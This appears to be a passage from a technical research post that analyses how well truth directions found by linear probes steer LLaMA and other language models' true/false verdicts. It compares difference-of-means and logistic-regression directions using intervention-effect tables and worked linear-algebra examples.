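| larger_than | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| larger_than + smaller_than | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
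| larger_than + smaller_than | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| larger_than + smaller_than | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |

(They also computed directions from likely and unlikely text, some of which had surprisingly large effects.)

It helps to add up the two NIEs for the same model and direction. With F and T again standing for the ordinary average scores of false and true statements, and F\* and T\* for the averages after the intervention, the definitions give

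NIE(false-to-true) + NIE(true-to-false) = 1 + (F\* − T\*) / (T − F)

So the sum is above 1 only if the false statements now score higher on average than the true ones. An intervention that merely stopped the model from answering would bring both groups' average scores to zero, and the sum would be exactly 1. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction from cities has a sum of 1.67, so the false statements ended up above the true ones by 67% of the original gap, which a general breakdown in the model's ability to answer can't explain.

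### In the 13B model, the type of direction matters most

The two directions were computed from the same cities activations and labels, but their effects differed greatly. Adding the difference of means moved false statements 77% of the way to the ordinary score of true ones, while adding the logistic-regression direction moved them 13% of the way. For true-to-false flips, the figures were 90% and 19%.

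Marks and Tegmark report that all three kinds of probe classify the Spanish statements about equally well, so accuracy did not predict the size of these effects. In the most extreme case, the logistic regression trained on larger_than and smaller_than classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly, but its direction had NIEs of only 0.07 and 0.13. A probe can thus be accurate on an unfamiliar topic even though its direction barely affects the model's verdict. Logistic regression's smaller effect may come partly from the length of its vector, which the scaling rule makes shorter, but Marks and Tegmark attribute it mainly to how logistic regression chooses its direction.

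The strongest result for the 13B model, 0.85 and 0.97, came from the difference of means for cities and neg_cities together. The difference of means for larger_than, a set of number comparisons, reached 0.71 and 0.79, close to the result for cities alone.

Bayat Makou and colleagues reproduced the strongest result, obtaining 0.88 and 0.98. They did not repeat the other interventions, so they did not check the low values for logistic regression. They also retrained some of the probes and compared 24 accuracy figures with the originals. The largest difference was 10.5 percentage points, so the intervention they repeated matched the original more closely than some of the classification results did.

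### In the 70B model, the difference nearly disappears

For cities, the logistic-regression direction's effects rose from 0.13 and 0.19 in the 13B model to 0.55 and 0.99 in the 70B model. The difference-of-means direction's true-to-false effect stayed about the same (0.89), while its false-to-true effect fell from 0.77 to 0.58. The larger model is therefore less sensitive to how the experimenter computes the direction, but not easier to steer in general.

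Marks and Tegmark write that the difference of means outperformed the alternatives "in 7/8 experimental conditions, often substantially". They don't define a condition, but the count fits if each combination of training set and model is one condition and the two kinds of flip are averaged:

| Training set | 13B, difference of means | 13B, best alternative | 70B, difference of means | 70B, best alternative |
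| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cities | 0.835 | 0.160 | 0.735 | 0.770 |
| cities + neg_cities | 0.910 | 0.520 | 0.880 | 0.805 |
| larger_than | 0.750 | 0.275 | 0.840 | 0.785 |
| larger_than + smaller_than | 0.395 | 0.125 | 0.845 | 0.795 |

The only loss in the eight comparisons is for cities in the 70B model. Counting each kind of flip separately gives the same proportion of wins, 14 out of 16. Both losses in that count are true-to-false flips in the 70B model, one for cities and one for cities with neg_cities.

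"Often substantially" applies only to the 13B model, where the difference of means leads by between 0.27 and 0.675. In the 70B model, it leads by at most 0.075. An average above 0.5 also means that the two groups changed places. In the 70B model, every direction in the full table exceeded 0.5. In the 13B model, three of the four difference-of-means directions did, but only one of the six others, CCS trained on cities and neg_cities, did, and barely.

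It is somewhat surprising that the interventions worked so well in the 70B model, because patching had found a group (b) there for statements about cities but not for the Spanish statements used in this test. Perhaps the model stores some of the relevant information about the Spanish statements at positions that the intervention did not change. That could have limited the false-to-true effects, but it evidently did not prevent true-to-false flips.

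### True statements flip more easily than false ones

The true-to-false NIE is higher than the false-to-true NIE in 19 of the table's 20 pairs. The exception is logistic regression on larger_than in the 13B model, where the false-to-true value is 0.28 and the true-to-false value is 0.27. The asymmetry is clearest in the 70B model, where the true-to-false values run from 0.89 to 1.03 and the false-to-true values from 0.54 to 0.81. In that model, subtracting a direction made true statements score about as low as false ones normally do, while adding it usually moved false statements only a little over halfway to the normal score of true ones.

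Both NIEs have the same denominator, so the scores moved further in one direction than the other. A symmetric push can produce this difference if the model is normally more confident about FALSE than about TRUE. The difference therefore doesn't establish that the model represents truth and falsehood differently, though Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue on other grounds that it does.

For example, suppose a model always answers either TRUE or FALSE, and gives TRUE a probability of 0.025 for a typical false statement and 0.75 for a typical true one. The scores are then −0.95 and +0.50. Now suppose that adding the vector raises log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) by 4, and subtracting it lowers the same quantity by 4:

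| | Score before | Score after | NIE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False statement, vector added | −0.95 | +0.17 | 0.77 |
| True statement, vector subtracted | +0.50 | −0.90 | 0.96 |

The push is equally strong both times, but the false statement starts much farther from the point where the model is undecided. This may explain the 70B results, but checking it would require the model's scores without the push, which the table of NIEs doesn't include.

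Whether a moderate NIE flips the typical verdict also depends on the ordinary scores. With the averages in this example, a false-to-true NIE of 0.55 would raise the average score of false statements to about −0.15, so the typical verdict would still be FALSE. If the ordinary averages were −0.6 and +0.8, the same NIE would raise it to +0.17, and the typical verdict would become TRUE. Several of the 70B model's false-to-true results are in this range, so they may not have changed the typical verdict.

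### Adding opposite statements helps for cities but not for numbers

In every true statement in larger_than, the first number is the larger one, so a difference of means computed from that set alone includes any feature the model uses to represent that order. In smaller_than, the first number is larger in the false statements, so combining the two sets should cancel this feature and give a better estimate of the truth direction. Combining cities with neg_cities should likewise cancel the association between a city and its country.

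In the 13B model, adding neg_cities to cities raised the two effects of the difference of means from 0.77 to 0.85 and from 0.90 to 0.97, and those of logistic regression from 0.13 to 0.33 and from 0.19 to 0.52. In the 70B model, it raised the false-to-true effect of the difference of means from 0.58 to 0.81.

For numbers, adding smaller_than to the larger_than training data reduced the effects in the 13B model instead of increasing them. The effects fell from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53 for the difference of means, and from 0.28 and 0.27 to 0.07 and 0.13 for logistic regression. But the probes trained on both sets classified the Spanish statements more accurately than those trained on larger_than alone. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and don't explain it. In the 70B model, adding smaller_than made little difference to steering.

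Adding opposite statements to the training data improved accuracy and weakened steering for numbers, but did the reverse for cities. In a comment on the LessWrong post *How well do truth probes generalise*, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth* mentions that, for the 13B model, probes trained on cities alone classify the Spanish statements better than probes trained on cities and neg_cities. Yet the combined set gives the stronger intervention.

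Some arithmetic suggests a possible explanation for the numbers. The two sets are the same size and each is half true, so the combined difference of means is just the average of the separate ones:

θ_combined = ½ (θ_larger + θ_smaller)

The length rule leaves a difference of means as it is, so nothing makes up for any cancellation. If effects were proportional to the vector added, the combined NIE would also be the average of the two separate NIEs. The effect of smaller_than alone would then have to be

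false-to-true: 2 × 0.26 − 0.71 = −0.19

true-to-false: 2 × 0.53 − 0.79 = 0.27

On average that is close to zero. These are only rough estimates, because scores level off near −1 and +1 and later layers can respond in other ways. (For cities, the same calculation implies that neg_cities alone would reach 0.93 and 1.04, more than cities itself.)

This would mean that the larger_than direction steers the 13B model partly through a feature that has the opposite sign in smaller_than, and so can't be truth. Combining the two datasets would remove that feature. The resulting direction could be better at classifying statements, because the feature is irrelevant to truth, but worse at changing the model's judgments, because the feature had contributed to that effect.

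Marks and Tegmark's plots of the activations fit this explanation. In the 13B model, true and false statements separate in opposite directions for larger_than and smaller_than. In the 70B model, where combining the sets did not reduce the effect, they separate along a common direction. But the plots are not conclusive, and Marks and Tegmark did not test this explanation. The simplest test would be to steer with a direction computed from smaller_than alone, a result their table does not include. Another would be to scale the combined vector up to the length of the larger_than vector and see how much of the effect returns.

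### How much weight the numbers can bear

All these results come from a single model family, as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge. Yu and colleagues have since flipped answers to factual statements in several families, and Du and colleagues have done so in Llama-3.1 and Mistral. The intervention table also omits LLaMA-2-7B, the smallest of the three models that Marks and Tegmark probed. The difference of means classified statements worse than the other methods in that model, so including it would have been a useful test of whether the difference of means still steers best.

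The use of a single test set is a more serious limitation. Its 354 statements all follow one template, and their truth is strongly correlated with how probable the text is. A direction that works on Spanish vocabulary might fail on statements about companies or on negated sentences, and the table has no results for either.

The table has no error bars either. The reproduction by Bayat Makou and colleagues came within 0.03, which gives a rough idea of the uncertainty, but it used fixed prompts and data splits, and a different pair of solved examples might change the scores more. The large differences in the 13B model are much bigger than 0.03. The difference of means scored lower in only one condition, cities in the 70B model, and the gap there (0.735 to 0.770) is small enough that another run could reverse the order. The same is true of some conditions where it scored slightly higher.

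There is also no result for a random vector of the same length. The sums above 1 show that the stronger interventions did more than disrupt the model, but some of the effect of the weaker ones could be general disruption. For instance, the difference of means computed from the combined number sets had a sum of 0.79 in the 13B model.

The numbers and claims differ between versions of the paper. An early version covered LLaMA-2-13B and the original LLaMA-13B (the source of the NIE of 1.41 mentioned earlier), but no 70B model. In it, Marks and Tegmark claimed that difference-of-means probes classify unfamiliar statements slightly better than the alternatives. In the 2024 version, they say only that these probes do about as well as the alternatives in the larger models, but they still claim that the difference of means steers better.

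In the discussion section of the 2024 version, Marks and Tegmark ask why the difference of means trained on cities and neg_cities performed poorly in the 70B model, but the published table of intervention results contradicts this. In that table, the method has an NIE of 0.81 for false-to-true, the highest for that model, and 0.95 for true-to-false. Marks and Tegmark may have meant the probe's classification accuracy, or the question may be left over from a draft with other results.

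## Why does the difference of means steer better than logistic regression?

In LLaMA-2-13B, adding the difference of means usually shifted verdicts several times as far as adding a logistic-regression direction computed from the same statements, although the two classified new statements about equally well. Li and colleagues had found a similar but smaller gap on TruthfulQA. The gap probably arises because classifying and steering require different vectors. A classifier needs a direction along which the activations of true and false statements overlap as little as possible, while a steering vector has to move a false statement's activation to where the activations of true statements lie.

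### Why a classifier tilts

Marks and Tegmark give a hypothetical case in which truth shifts the activations along one direction and an unrelated feature, such as the size of the city mentioned, shifts them along another that isn't perpendicular to it. True and false statements mention equally large cities on average, so city size cancels out of the difference of means. But city size still varies from statement to statement, and part of that variation falls along the truth direction, which makes true and false statements harder to separate there. Logistic regression therefore tilts its direction away from the truth direction so that city size affects its score less.

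How far it tilts depends on the covariance matrix S, which records how much activations vary among statements with the same label and which of these variations go together. Write d for the difference of means, μ⁺ − μ⁻. If the activations of true and false statements follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same S, the log-odds that an activation x comes from a true statement are

log [P(true | x) / P(false | x)] = (S⁻¹d) · x + constant

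The quadratic terms in x cancel because both groups have the same covariance S. Logistic regression models the log-odds as w · x + b, so with unlimited data it finds a w proportional to S⁻¹d, where d is the difference of means. Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks d in directions where statements with the same label vary a lot and enlarges it where they vary little.

Here is an example with two dimensions instead of 5,120:

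d = (2, 0)

S = [[5.5, 4.5], [4.5, 5.5]]

The averages of true and false statements differ only in the first coordinate. This S is what one gets from random noise with variance 1 in every direction plus city size, which adds variance 9 along the diagonal (1, 1). The inverse of S is [[0.55, −0.45], [−0.45, 0.55]], so

w = S⁻¹d = (1.1, −0.9)

The classifier gives the second coordinate a large negative weight even though true and false statements have the same average there. This coordinate indicates city size, so the classifier can use it to subtract city size from the first coordinate. The classifier gets 77% of statements right when half are true and half are false, compared with 67% for a classifier that uses d. The cosine between w and d is 0.77 (it would be 1 if they pointed the same way and 0 if they were perpendicular).

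### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they train classifiers on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes between a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the data, and a pattern, the change that the signal makes in the data. Filter weights could mislead a surgeon who needs to know where a function originates before removing brain tissue. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that a classifier often gives weight to brain sources that carry no relevant signal, just to cancel correlated noise. The weight of −0.9 in the example also cancels correlated noise.

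Multiplying a filter by the covariance of all the data, with both classes together, turns it into a pattern. In the example, that matrix is [[6.5, 4.5], [4.5, 5.5]], and multiplying it by w gives (3.1, 0), which points along d. Sadeghi and Becker show that for any S, if the filter is S⁻¹d, the pattern is d. The difference of means is thus the pattern that truth produces in the activations, and logistic regression finds a filter for detecting it.

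The filter also changes with the noise, while the pattern doesn't. If both coordinates have the same variance and their correlation is ρ, the filter in the example is proportional to (1, −ρ), and its cosine with d is 1/√(1 + ρ²). *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) illustrates how the filter becomes more accurate and turns further from the difference of means as the correlation grows. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), a study of concept directions in neural networks, reports a simulation with a known signal in which only the pattern recovered the signal's direction when the noise was rotated.

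Marks and Tegmark use the corrected direction, S⁻¹d, to classify held-out statements from the dataset they trained on. They use the plain difference of means, d, to steer and to classify statements from other datasets, which may have different noise.

Real probes deviate from the formula because there is too little data to estimate S. For larger_than, Marks and Tegmark trained on 1,584 statements in a space of 5,120 dimensions. With so few statements, many directions separate the training data perfectly, and logistic regression tends towards the one that leaves the widest margin between true and false statements. That direction can depend on which statements are in the sample.

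*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a direction depends on its training examples by repeatedly dropping a fifth of them and recomputing the direction, using six datasets and three models. For logistic regression with a preset penalty on large weights, the typical cosine between two such directions was 0.81. Tuning the penalty raised it to 0.90, and the difference of means was more stable still. But at the best layer, across six models, tuned logistic regression classified about 4 percentage points more accurately than the difference of means.

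### Part of the gap comes from length

For the classifier in the example, Marks and Tegmark's length rule gives

θ = (w · d) / (w · w) × w = (2.2 / 2.02) × (1.1, −0.9) ≈ (1.20, −0.98)

Adding θ moves an activation 60% of the way from the false average to the true one. It also moves the activation almost a full unit along the second coordinate, where the two averages are equal.

The rule projects d onto the classifier's direction, w. If φ is the angle between w and d, the projection has length |d| cos φ, and its component along d has length |d| cos² φ. One factor of cos φ arises because the projection is shorter than d, and the other because it points in a different direction from d. In the example, cos φ is 0.77, so the component along d is about 0.77² ≈ 0.60 times as long as d.

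This allows a rough estimate for the 13B model. With directions from cities, the false-to-true effect of logistic regression was 0.13 and that of the difference of means 0.77, a ratio of 0.17. If only the movement along d mattered and effects were proportional to it, cos φ would be √0.17, or about 0.41. A logistic-regression vector as long as d would then have had 41% of the effect of d instead of 17%. Length would account for a good part of the measured gap, but a large difference would remain. (The estimate ignores that scores level off near −1 and +1 and that Marks and Tegmark add the vector at several layers. Computing the actual cosine would be an easy check.)

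The probe's own score can't measure whether steering succeeded, because the length rule scales every vector to raise its probe's score from the average false value to the average true value. In the example, both θ and d raise the classifier's score by 2.2. The logistic-regression vectors in LLaMA-2-13B were scaled by the same rule, but they changed the model's verdicts only slightly.

Gao and colleagues use the probe's score in their main steering test. They add a multiple of the probe's direction, w, until the probe's probability estimate passes 0.9999 or falls below 0.0001, and count that as success. The success rate was 100% in all eight tests. Adding a vector of length α along w raises the probe's score by α|w|, so a large enough α always works, even for a feature that the model never uses. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that success by this measure doesn't guarantee good output, so they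 also had a language model judge movie-related texts written under steering. That test concerned sentiment and compared the probe's direction with another way of estimating concept directions, not with the difference of means. Neither test measured TRUE and FALSE verdicts.

### What the later layers respond to

The 60% figure in the example applies if the verdict depends only on movement along d. But the later layers might compensate for city size, as the classifier does. Suppose they respond to a weighted sum of the coordinates, β · x. The table shows how far each vector shifts that sum for different choices of β, and how well the sum would classify statements.

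| Weights β | Accuracy as a classifier | Shift from adding d | Shift from adding θ | θ relative to d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1.1, −0.9) | 77% | 2.20 | 2.20 | 100% |
| (1, −1) | 76% | 2.00 | 2.18 | 109% |
| (1, 0) | 67% | 2.00 | 1.20 | 60% |
| (1, 1) | 59% | 2.00 | 0.22 | 11% |
| (1, 2) | 56% | 2.00 | −0.76 | −38% |

If the later layers weight the coordinates as the best classifier does, the two vectors are equally effective. If those layers cancel out city size entirely, the classifier's vector is slightly better. But if city size still affects their response, the classifier's vector loses most of its effect, and in the last row it pushes the verdict the wrong way.

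The difference of means doesn't have this weakness. For any β,

β · (μ⁻ + d) = β · μ⁺

so adding d always gives the average false statement the response that the average true statement ordinarily gets. Of all vectors, only d does this for every β.

The large gap in LLaMA-2-13B therefore suggests that the later layers weight activations differently from a probe trained on a single dataset. That would be unsurprising, because a probe trained on statements about cities adapts to the noise in those statements, while the model has to process every kind of text.

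EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, formalized this idea as a theorem in a blog post about Marks and Tegmark's result. Suppose the experimenter knows only that some linear predictor with unknown weights β predicts the labels better than a constant guess. Then β · d must be positive, so adding d moves the response the right way. Conversely, any β with β · d > 0 can give such a predictor, with suitable scaling and a suitable constant. Adding a vector in any direction other than that of d would move the response the wrong way for some of these β, as in the table's last row. The difference of means is therefore the best choice in the worst case.

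The theorem holds even if the model's own concept doesn't exactly match the experimenter's labels. If some labels are wrong, or the model uses something that merely correlates with truth, d still moves the response in the right direction. The difference of means is therefore a robust steering vector, but successful steering doesn't show that the model's concept is truth.

The guarantee covers only the worst case among linear responses. A language model's later layers aren't linear, and another direction may shift its actual response further. So the theorem explains why the difference of means is a safe choice, but we have to measure whether it is the strongest.

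### Removing truth instead of adding it

In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved a related theorem about erasing a concept from the activations, which Marks and Tegmark restate. If the average activation is the same for true and false statements, no linear predictor of the labels can do better than a constant guess under the logistic loss or any other convex loss. A linear predictor's average output depends only on the average activation, so it would be the same for both groups. Any variation around that average can only raise the expected loss.

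Erasing truth by projecting out a single direction therefore requires projecting out d, since otherwise the averages would still differ. In the example, projecting out d leaves only the second coordinate, where true and false statements have identical distributions, so a new classifier would be right 50% of the time. Projecting out w, the direction that detects truth best, leaves averages that differ by (0.80, 0.98), and a new classifier could still be right 58% of the time.

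However, "no better than a constant guess" refers to expected loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank members of one group above the other when the group averages are equal. For example, if 90% of true statements score 1, the other 10% score −9, and all false statements score 0, both groups average 0, but a random true statement outranks a random false one 90% of the time.

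### Comparing directions at an equal side effect

Sadeghi and Becker tested the theory without relying on the length rule. They compared directions at equal side effects, so none could do worse merely because its vector was shorter. They also tested a whole family of directions between the two extremes:

w_λ ∝ (S + λI)⁻¹ d

Here I is the identity matrix and λ controls how much the noise matters. A small λ gives a classifier that adjusts for S, and a very large one gives the difference of means. They express λ in multiples of τ, the average variance per dimension. In the two-dimensional example, the cosine with d is 0.77 at λ = 0, 0.93 at λ = τ and 0.997 at λ = 10τ. In real activations the variance is much less even, and the directions at the classifier end of the family had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with d. (Sadeghi and Becker computed all these directions from the formula. They did not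 train logistic-regression probes.)

They tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, on post-trained versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, they computed directions from the answers to 408 TruthfulQA questions and steered on the other 409. They measured the log-likelihood of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. For sentiment, they used restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp and measured whether the model continued a review with positive or negative words.

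For both concepts and in all three models, the best classifier was at or near λ = τ. It ranked a randomly chosen positive example above a negative one 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the difference of means. The best steering directions were much closer to the difference of means, with λ between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, the best classifier had 21% of the steering effect of the difference of means in LLaMA, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma.

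At an equal side effect, the directions at the classifier end could be applied at 1.3 to 1.5 times the strength of the difference of means, but they still had less effect on truthfulness, so their angle must be the main problem. To check this, Sadeghi and Becker assumed that only movement along d matters and predicted each direction's effect from its cosine with d and the strength allowed. Their predictions for the best truthfulness classifiers were 38%, 33% and 33%, which were roughly right for LLaMA and Qwen but much too low for Gemma.

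Gemma's difference of means is unusual because it steers well but classifies true and false answers barely better than chance (60%). Much of its length lies along directions that neither separate the classes nor influence the answer, which lowers its cosine similarity with every other direction.

### Where the pattern is less clear

Sentiment was an exception in the main experiment. The best sentiment classifiers steered about as well as the difference of means, and an intermediate direction, chosen on one set of reviews and tested on another, steered 27% to 56% better. But the classifier's input was the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the phrase "Overall, the experience was". Sadeghi and Becker therefore repeated the experiment with matching texts. They also matched the truthfulness texts, mainly by dropping an instruction that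 appeared only in the steering prompt. The table shows the steering effect at λ = τ as a share of the effect of the difference of means.

| Concept | Model | Original texts | Matched texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthfulness | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 79% | 34% |
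| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 54% |

With matched texts, sentiment looks much more like truthfulness. The intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen.

But for truthfulness in Gemma, the direction at λ = τ now steered better than the difference of means, mostly because the difference of means had become weaker. Its effect on the answers fell from 0.56 to 0.19 without the instruction. The range of 21% to 64% is therefore specific to one set of prompts.

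How well the difference of means steers also depends on the layer. When Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths, it was among the best directions for steering truthfulness at the middle depths, but not at every depth. At layer 20 of Qwen, for example, an intermediate direction shifted the answers by 0.30, while the difference of means shifted them by 0.13. Still, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for classifying was. The one exception was an early layer of LLaMA, where the difference of means did not steer truthfulness at all.

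These results are about the relative likelihood of answers, not TRUE and FALSE verdicts, and a shift in likelihood need not change which answer is most likely. They support the geometric explanation for the gap in LLaMA-2-13B, but they don't replicate the gap.

### Moving the directions to another model

Sadeghi and Becker also moved both kinds of vector between models. Activations in different models have different dimensions, so they fitted linear maps that predict one model's activations from another's on neutral text. A steering vector is a displacement, so it goes through the map from the old model to the new one. A probe is a set of weights for reading activations, so it needs the transpose of the map from the new model to the old one.

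When Sadeghi and Becker moved Gemma's truthfulness vector to LLaMA and Qwen as a displacement, it had 62% of the effect of LLaMA's own vector and 69% of the effect of Qwen's. It did not steer towards truthful answers when they moved it as if it were a probe.

Even with the right map for each, steering vectors transferred between models less well than probes. The probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, while the steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect. The steering vector lost more in 11 of 12 comparisons. However, the two percentages measure different things, and losses are harder to see when performance is near the maximum. On a scale that corrects for this, probes did better in nine of the 12 comparisons, including all six for truthfulness. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts worse than neutral text, so some of the loss may come from the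 maps rather than from real differences between the models.

### When the two directions nearly coincide

The choice of method sometimes hardly matters. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) computed difference-of-means and logistic regression directions for honesty and compassion. They had the models answer under contrasting instructions, such as to admit a past mistake or to deflect questions about it, and averaged the activations over each response. The table gives the cosine between the two directions, averaged across layers.

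| Behaviour | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3.6-27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compassion | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Honesty | 0.94 | 0.80 |

They steered with the logistic-regression direction and raised Llama's average honesty score from 24 to as much as 77 out of 100 when the instructions told it to deflect. So a logistic-regression direction can steer well, but it steers poorly when it points away from the difference of means.

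The mathematics of logistic regression suggests why the angle varies so much. With the usual penalty on squared weights, which Herbster and colleagues used, the solution is

w ∝ Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 or 0 for the two classes and pᵢ is the classifier's estimate for example i. This is a difference between two weighted means, in which each example counts in proportion to the classifier's remaining error on it. If the errors are all about equal, as they are under a very strong penalty, w points along the ordinary difference of means. If the classes overlap, the examples near or beyond the boundary count most and can pull w away. That agrees with the lower cosine for honesty in Qwen, where Herbster and colleagues found the classes harder to separate.

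They suggest that logistic regression may be preferable in such cases because it optimizes for separating the classes. This is right for classification, but Sadeghi and Becker's results indicate that it doesn't hold for steering. Honesty here is also a way of behaving under instructions, so the cosines may not be similar for the truth of statements.

The gap also nearly vanished in LLaMA-2-70B. The two directions may be closer together in that model. Or its later layers may weight the activations more like a good classifier would, in which case the angle wouldn't matter. There could also be a difference that the true-to-false scores don't show, because nearly all of those effects were close to 1 and a score can't fall below −1. But that limit wouldn't explain why the false-to-true effects were similar for cities, since those were well short of the maximum. Measuring the cosine between the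 directions in the 70B model would show whether they are closer together.

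## Does a direction learned on one dataset flip judgments on others?

Marks and Tegmark tested all their directions on one set of statements about Spanish vocabulary. Du and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on six datasets. For each model and dataset, they computed a difference of means from the other five datasets and used it to try to flip the model's verdicts on the one left out. The table gives the intervention effect (IE), the shift in the average score as a share of the largest possible shift.

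| Test dataset | True example | IE, Llama-3.1-8B | IE, Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cities | The city of Kozhikode is in India. | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| element_symb | Arsenic has the symbol As. | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| sp_en_trans | The Spanish word 'bosque' means 'forest'. | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| inventors | Levi Strauss lived in the U.S. | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| animal_class | The otter is a mammal. | 0.72 | 0.63 |
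| facts | Birds have feathers and wings. | 0.61 | 0.59 |

All twelve values are above 0.5, which is enough to move the average score across zero. If false statements start at an average score of F, they end at F + IE × (1 − F), which is positive whenever the IE exceeds −F / (1 − F). That fraction is at most ½, reached when the model is completely certain (F = −1). The same limit holds for true statements. However, the paper gives one figure per dataset and doesn't separate false-to-true flips from true-to-false flips. If that figure averages the two, the IE for one of them could still be below 0.5.

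So a direction can carry over to a new topic, but the test is less demanding in other ways. All six datasets are about facts that the model has to recall, and the statements in five of them mostly assign an attribute to a named thing. The exception, facts, has more varied sentences and the lowest IE in both models. The four solved examples in each prompt also came from the test dataset, so only the vector came from a different topic. We also can't tell how much of the effect is lost in the transfer, because there are no results for a direction computed from the test dataset itself.

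The cities result is probably the most informative. That dataset has 1,496 of the 3,167 statements, so if Du and colleagues used them all, it made up at least half of the training data in the other five tests. When they left it out, the direction learned from the remaining datasets still had an IE of 0.83, the highest in Llama.

### Transfer of classification is a different matter

Du and colleagues also used the same kind of direction to classify the statements in the left-out dataset. Accuracy was a poor guide to how well the direction steered:

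| Test dataset | Accuracy, Llama | IE, Llama | Accuracy, Mistral | IE, Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| animal_class | 97% | 0.72 | 99% | 0.63 |
| sp_en_trans | 97% | 0.78 | 84% | 0.77 |
| inventors | 93% | 0.73 | 91% | 0.63 |
| element_symb | 92% | 0.79 | 75% | 0.71 |
| cities | 81% | 0.83 | 94% | 0.65 |
| facts | 77% | 0.61 | 75% | 0.59 |

In Llama, the direction classified statements about animals much better than statements about cities, but it steered the model's judgments better on the statements about cities. In Mistral, it misclassified a quarter of the statements about chemical symbols but still had its second-highest indirect effect (IE) on them.

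Part of the reason may be that a classifier needs a threshold as well as a direction. The paper's formula, p = σ(h · t), where h is the activation and t the direction, has no constant term, so the threshold is zero for every dataset. If the activations for a new topic are shifted to one side, the classifier mislabels many statements even though the true ones still score higher than the false ones. Such a shift doesn't matter for steering, which only needs the vector to point the right way.

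### The base model's direction still works after post-training

Du and colleagues next added the base model's directions to two post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one with only supervised fine-tuning and one that was a finished assistant. They compared the effect with that of adding each model's own direction.

| Test dataset | Fine-tuned model, own direction | Fine-tuned model, base direction | Assistant, own direction | Assistant, base direction |
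| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cities | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| element_symb | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| sp_en_trans | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| inventors | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| animal_class | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| facts | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The differences are tiny, and nearly all favour the base model's direction. The same is true of Mistral's assistant version, where the base direction was between 0.00 and 0.02 better. The fine-tuned Mistral model is excluded because probes classified its activations no better than chance. Across both families, the base direction did at least as well as the model's own in 17 of 18 comparisons. It's odd that a direction from another model should work even slightly better. The base model's vectors may be longer, which would matter because the experiment used each vector at its original length.

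The same paper found that a direction for refusing requests transferred poorly from the base Llama model to the assistant. The assistant's own refusal direction made it refuse 100% of harmless requests, while the base model's raised refusals only to 8%. Post-training therefore changed how the model represents refusal but left the direction for plain factual truth largely in place.

### Why negation is harder

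Levinstein and Herrmann had found that inserting "not" was enough to break earlier truth probes. A little algebra shows how this can happen and what it would mean for steering. Let t_A be the average activation of true affirmative statements minus that of false ones, and let t_N be the same difference for negated statements. We can write the two vectors as

t_A = g + p

t_N = g − p

where g is half their sum and p half their difference. The general part, g, points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-dependent part, p, points from false to true in affirmative statements but from true to false in negated ones. The close association between a city and its country, for example, would contribute to p, because it accompanies truth in cities and falsehood in neg_cities.

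Marks and Tegmark plotted LLaMA-2-13B's activations for cities and neg_cities at different layers and found that the relation between the two axes changes from layer to layer. The table lists the three cases with idealized cosines, for t_A and t_N of equal length. The last column gives the effect of adding t_A to a false negated statement, measured along the line from the average false negated statement to the average true one.

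| Layers | Axes of cities and neg_cities | Cosine | Parts present | Movement of a false negated statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | Opposed | −1 | Only p | The full gap, in the wrong direction |
| Around 12 | Perpendicular | 0 | g and p, equally long | None |
| Later | Aligned | 1 | Only g | The full gap, in the right direction |

They suggest that the model builds more abstract features as it processes the statement, moving from something like close association towards something like truth. The middle row matters most for steering because they added their vectors in layers 8 to 14 of this model, a range that includes the layer where the two axes are perpendicular.

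In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace in models from several families, spanned by a general truth direction and a polarity-dependent one. They argue that a probe trained only on affirmative statements fails on negated ones because it learns a mixture of the two directions.

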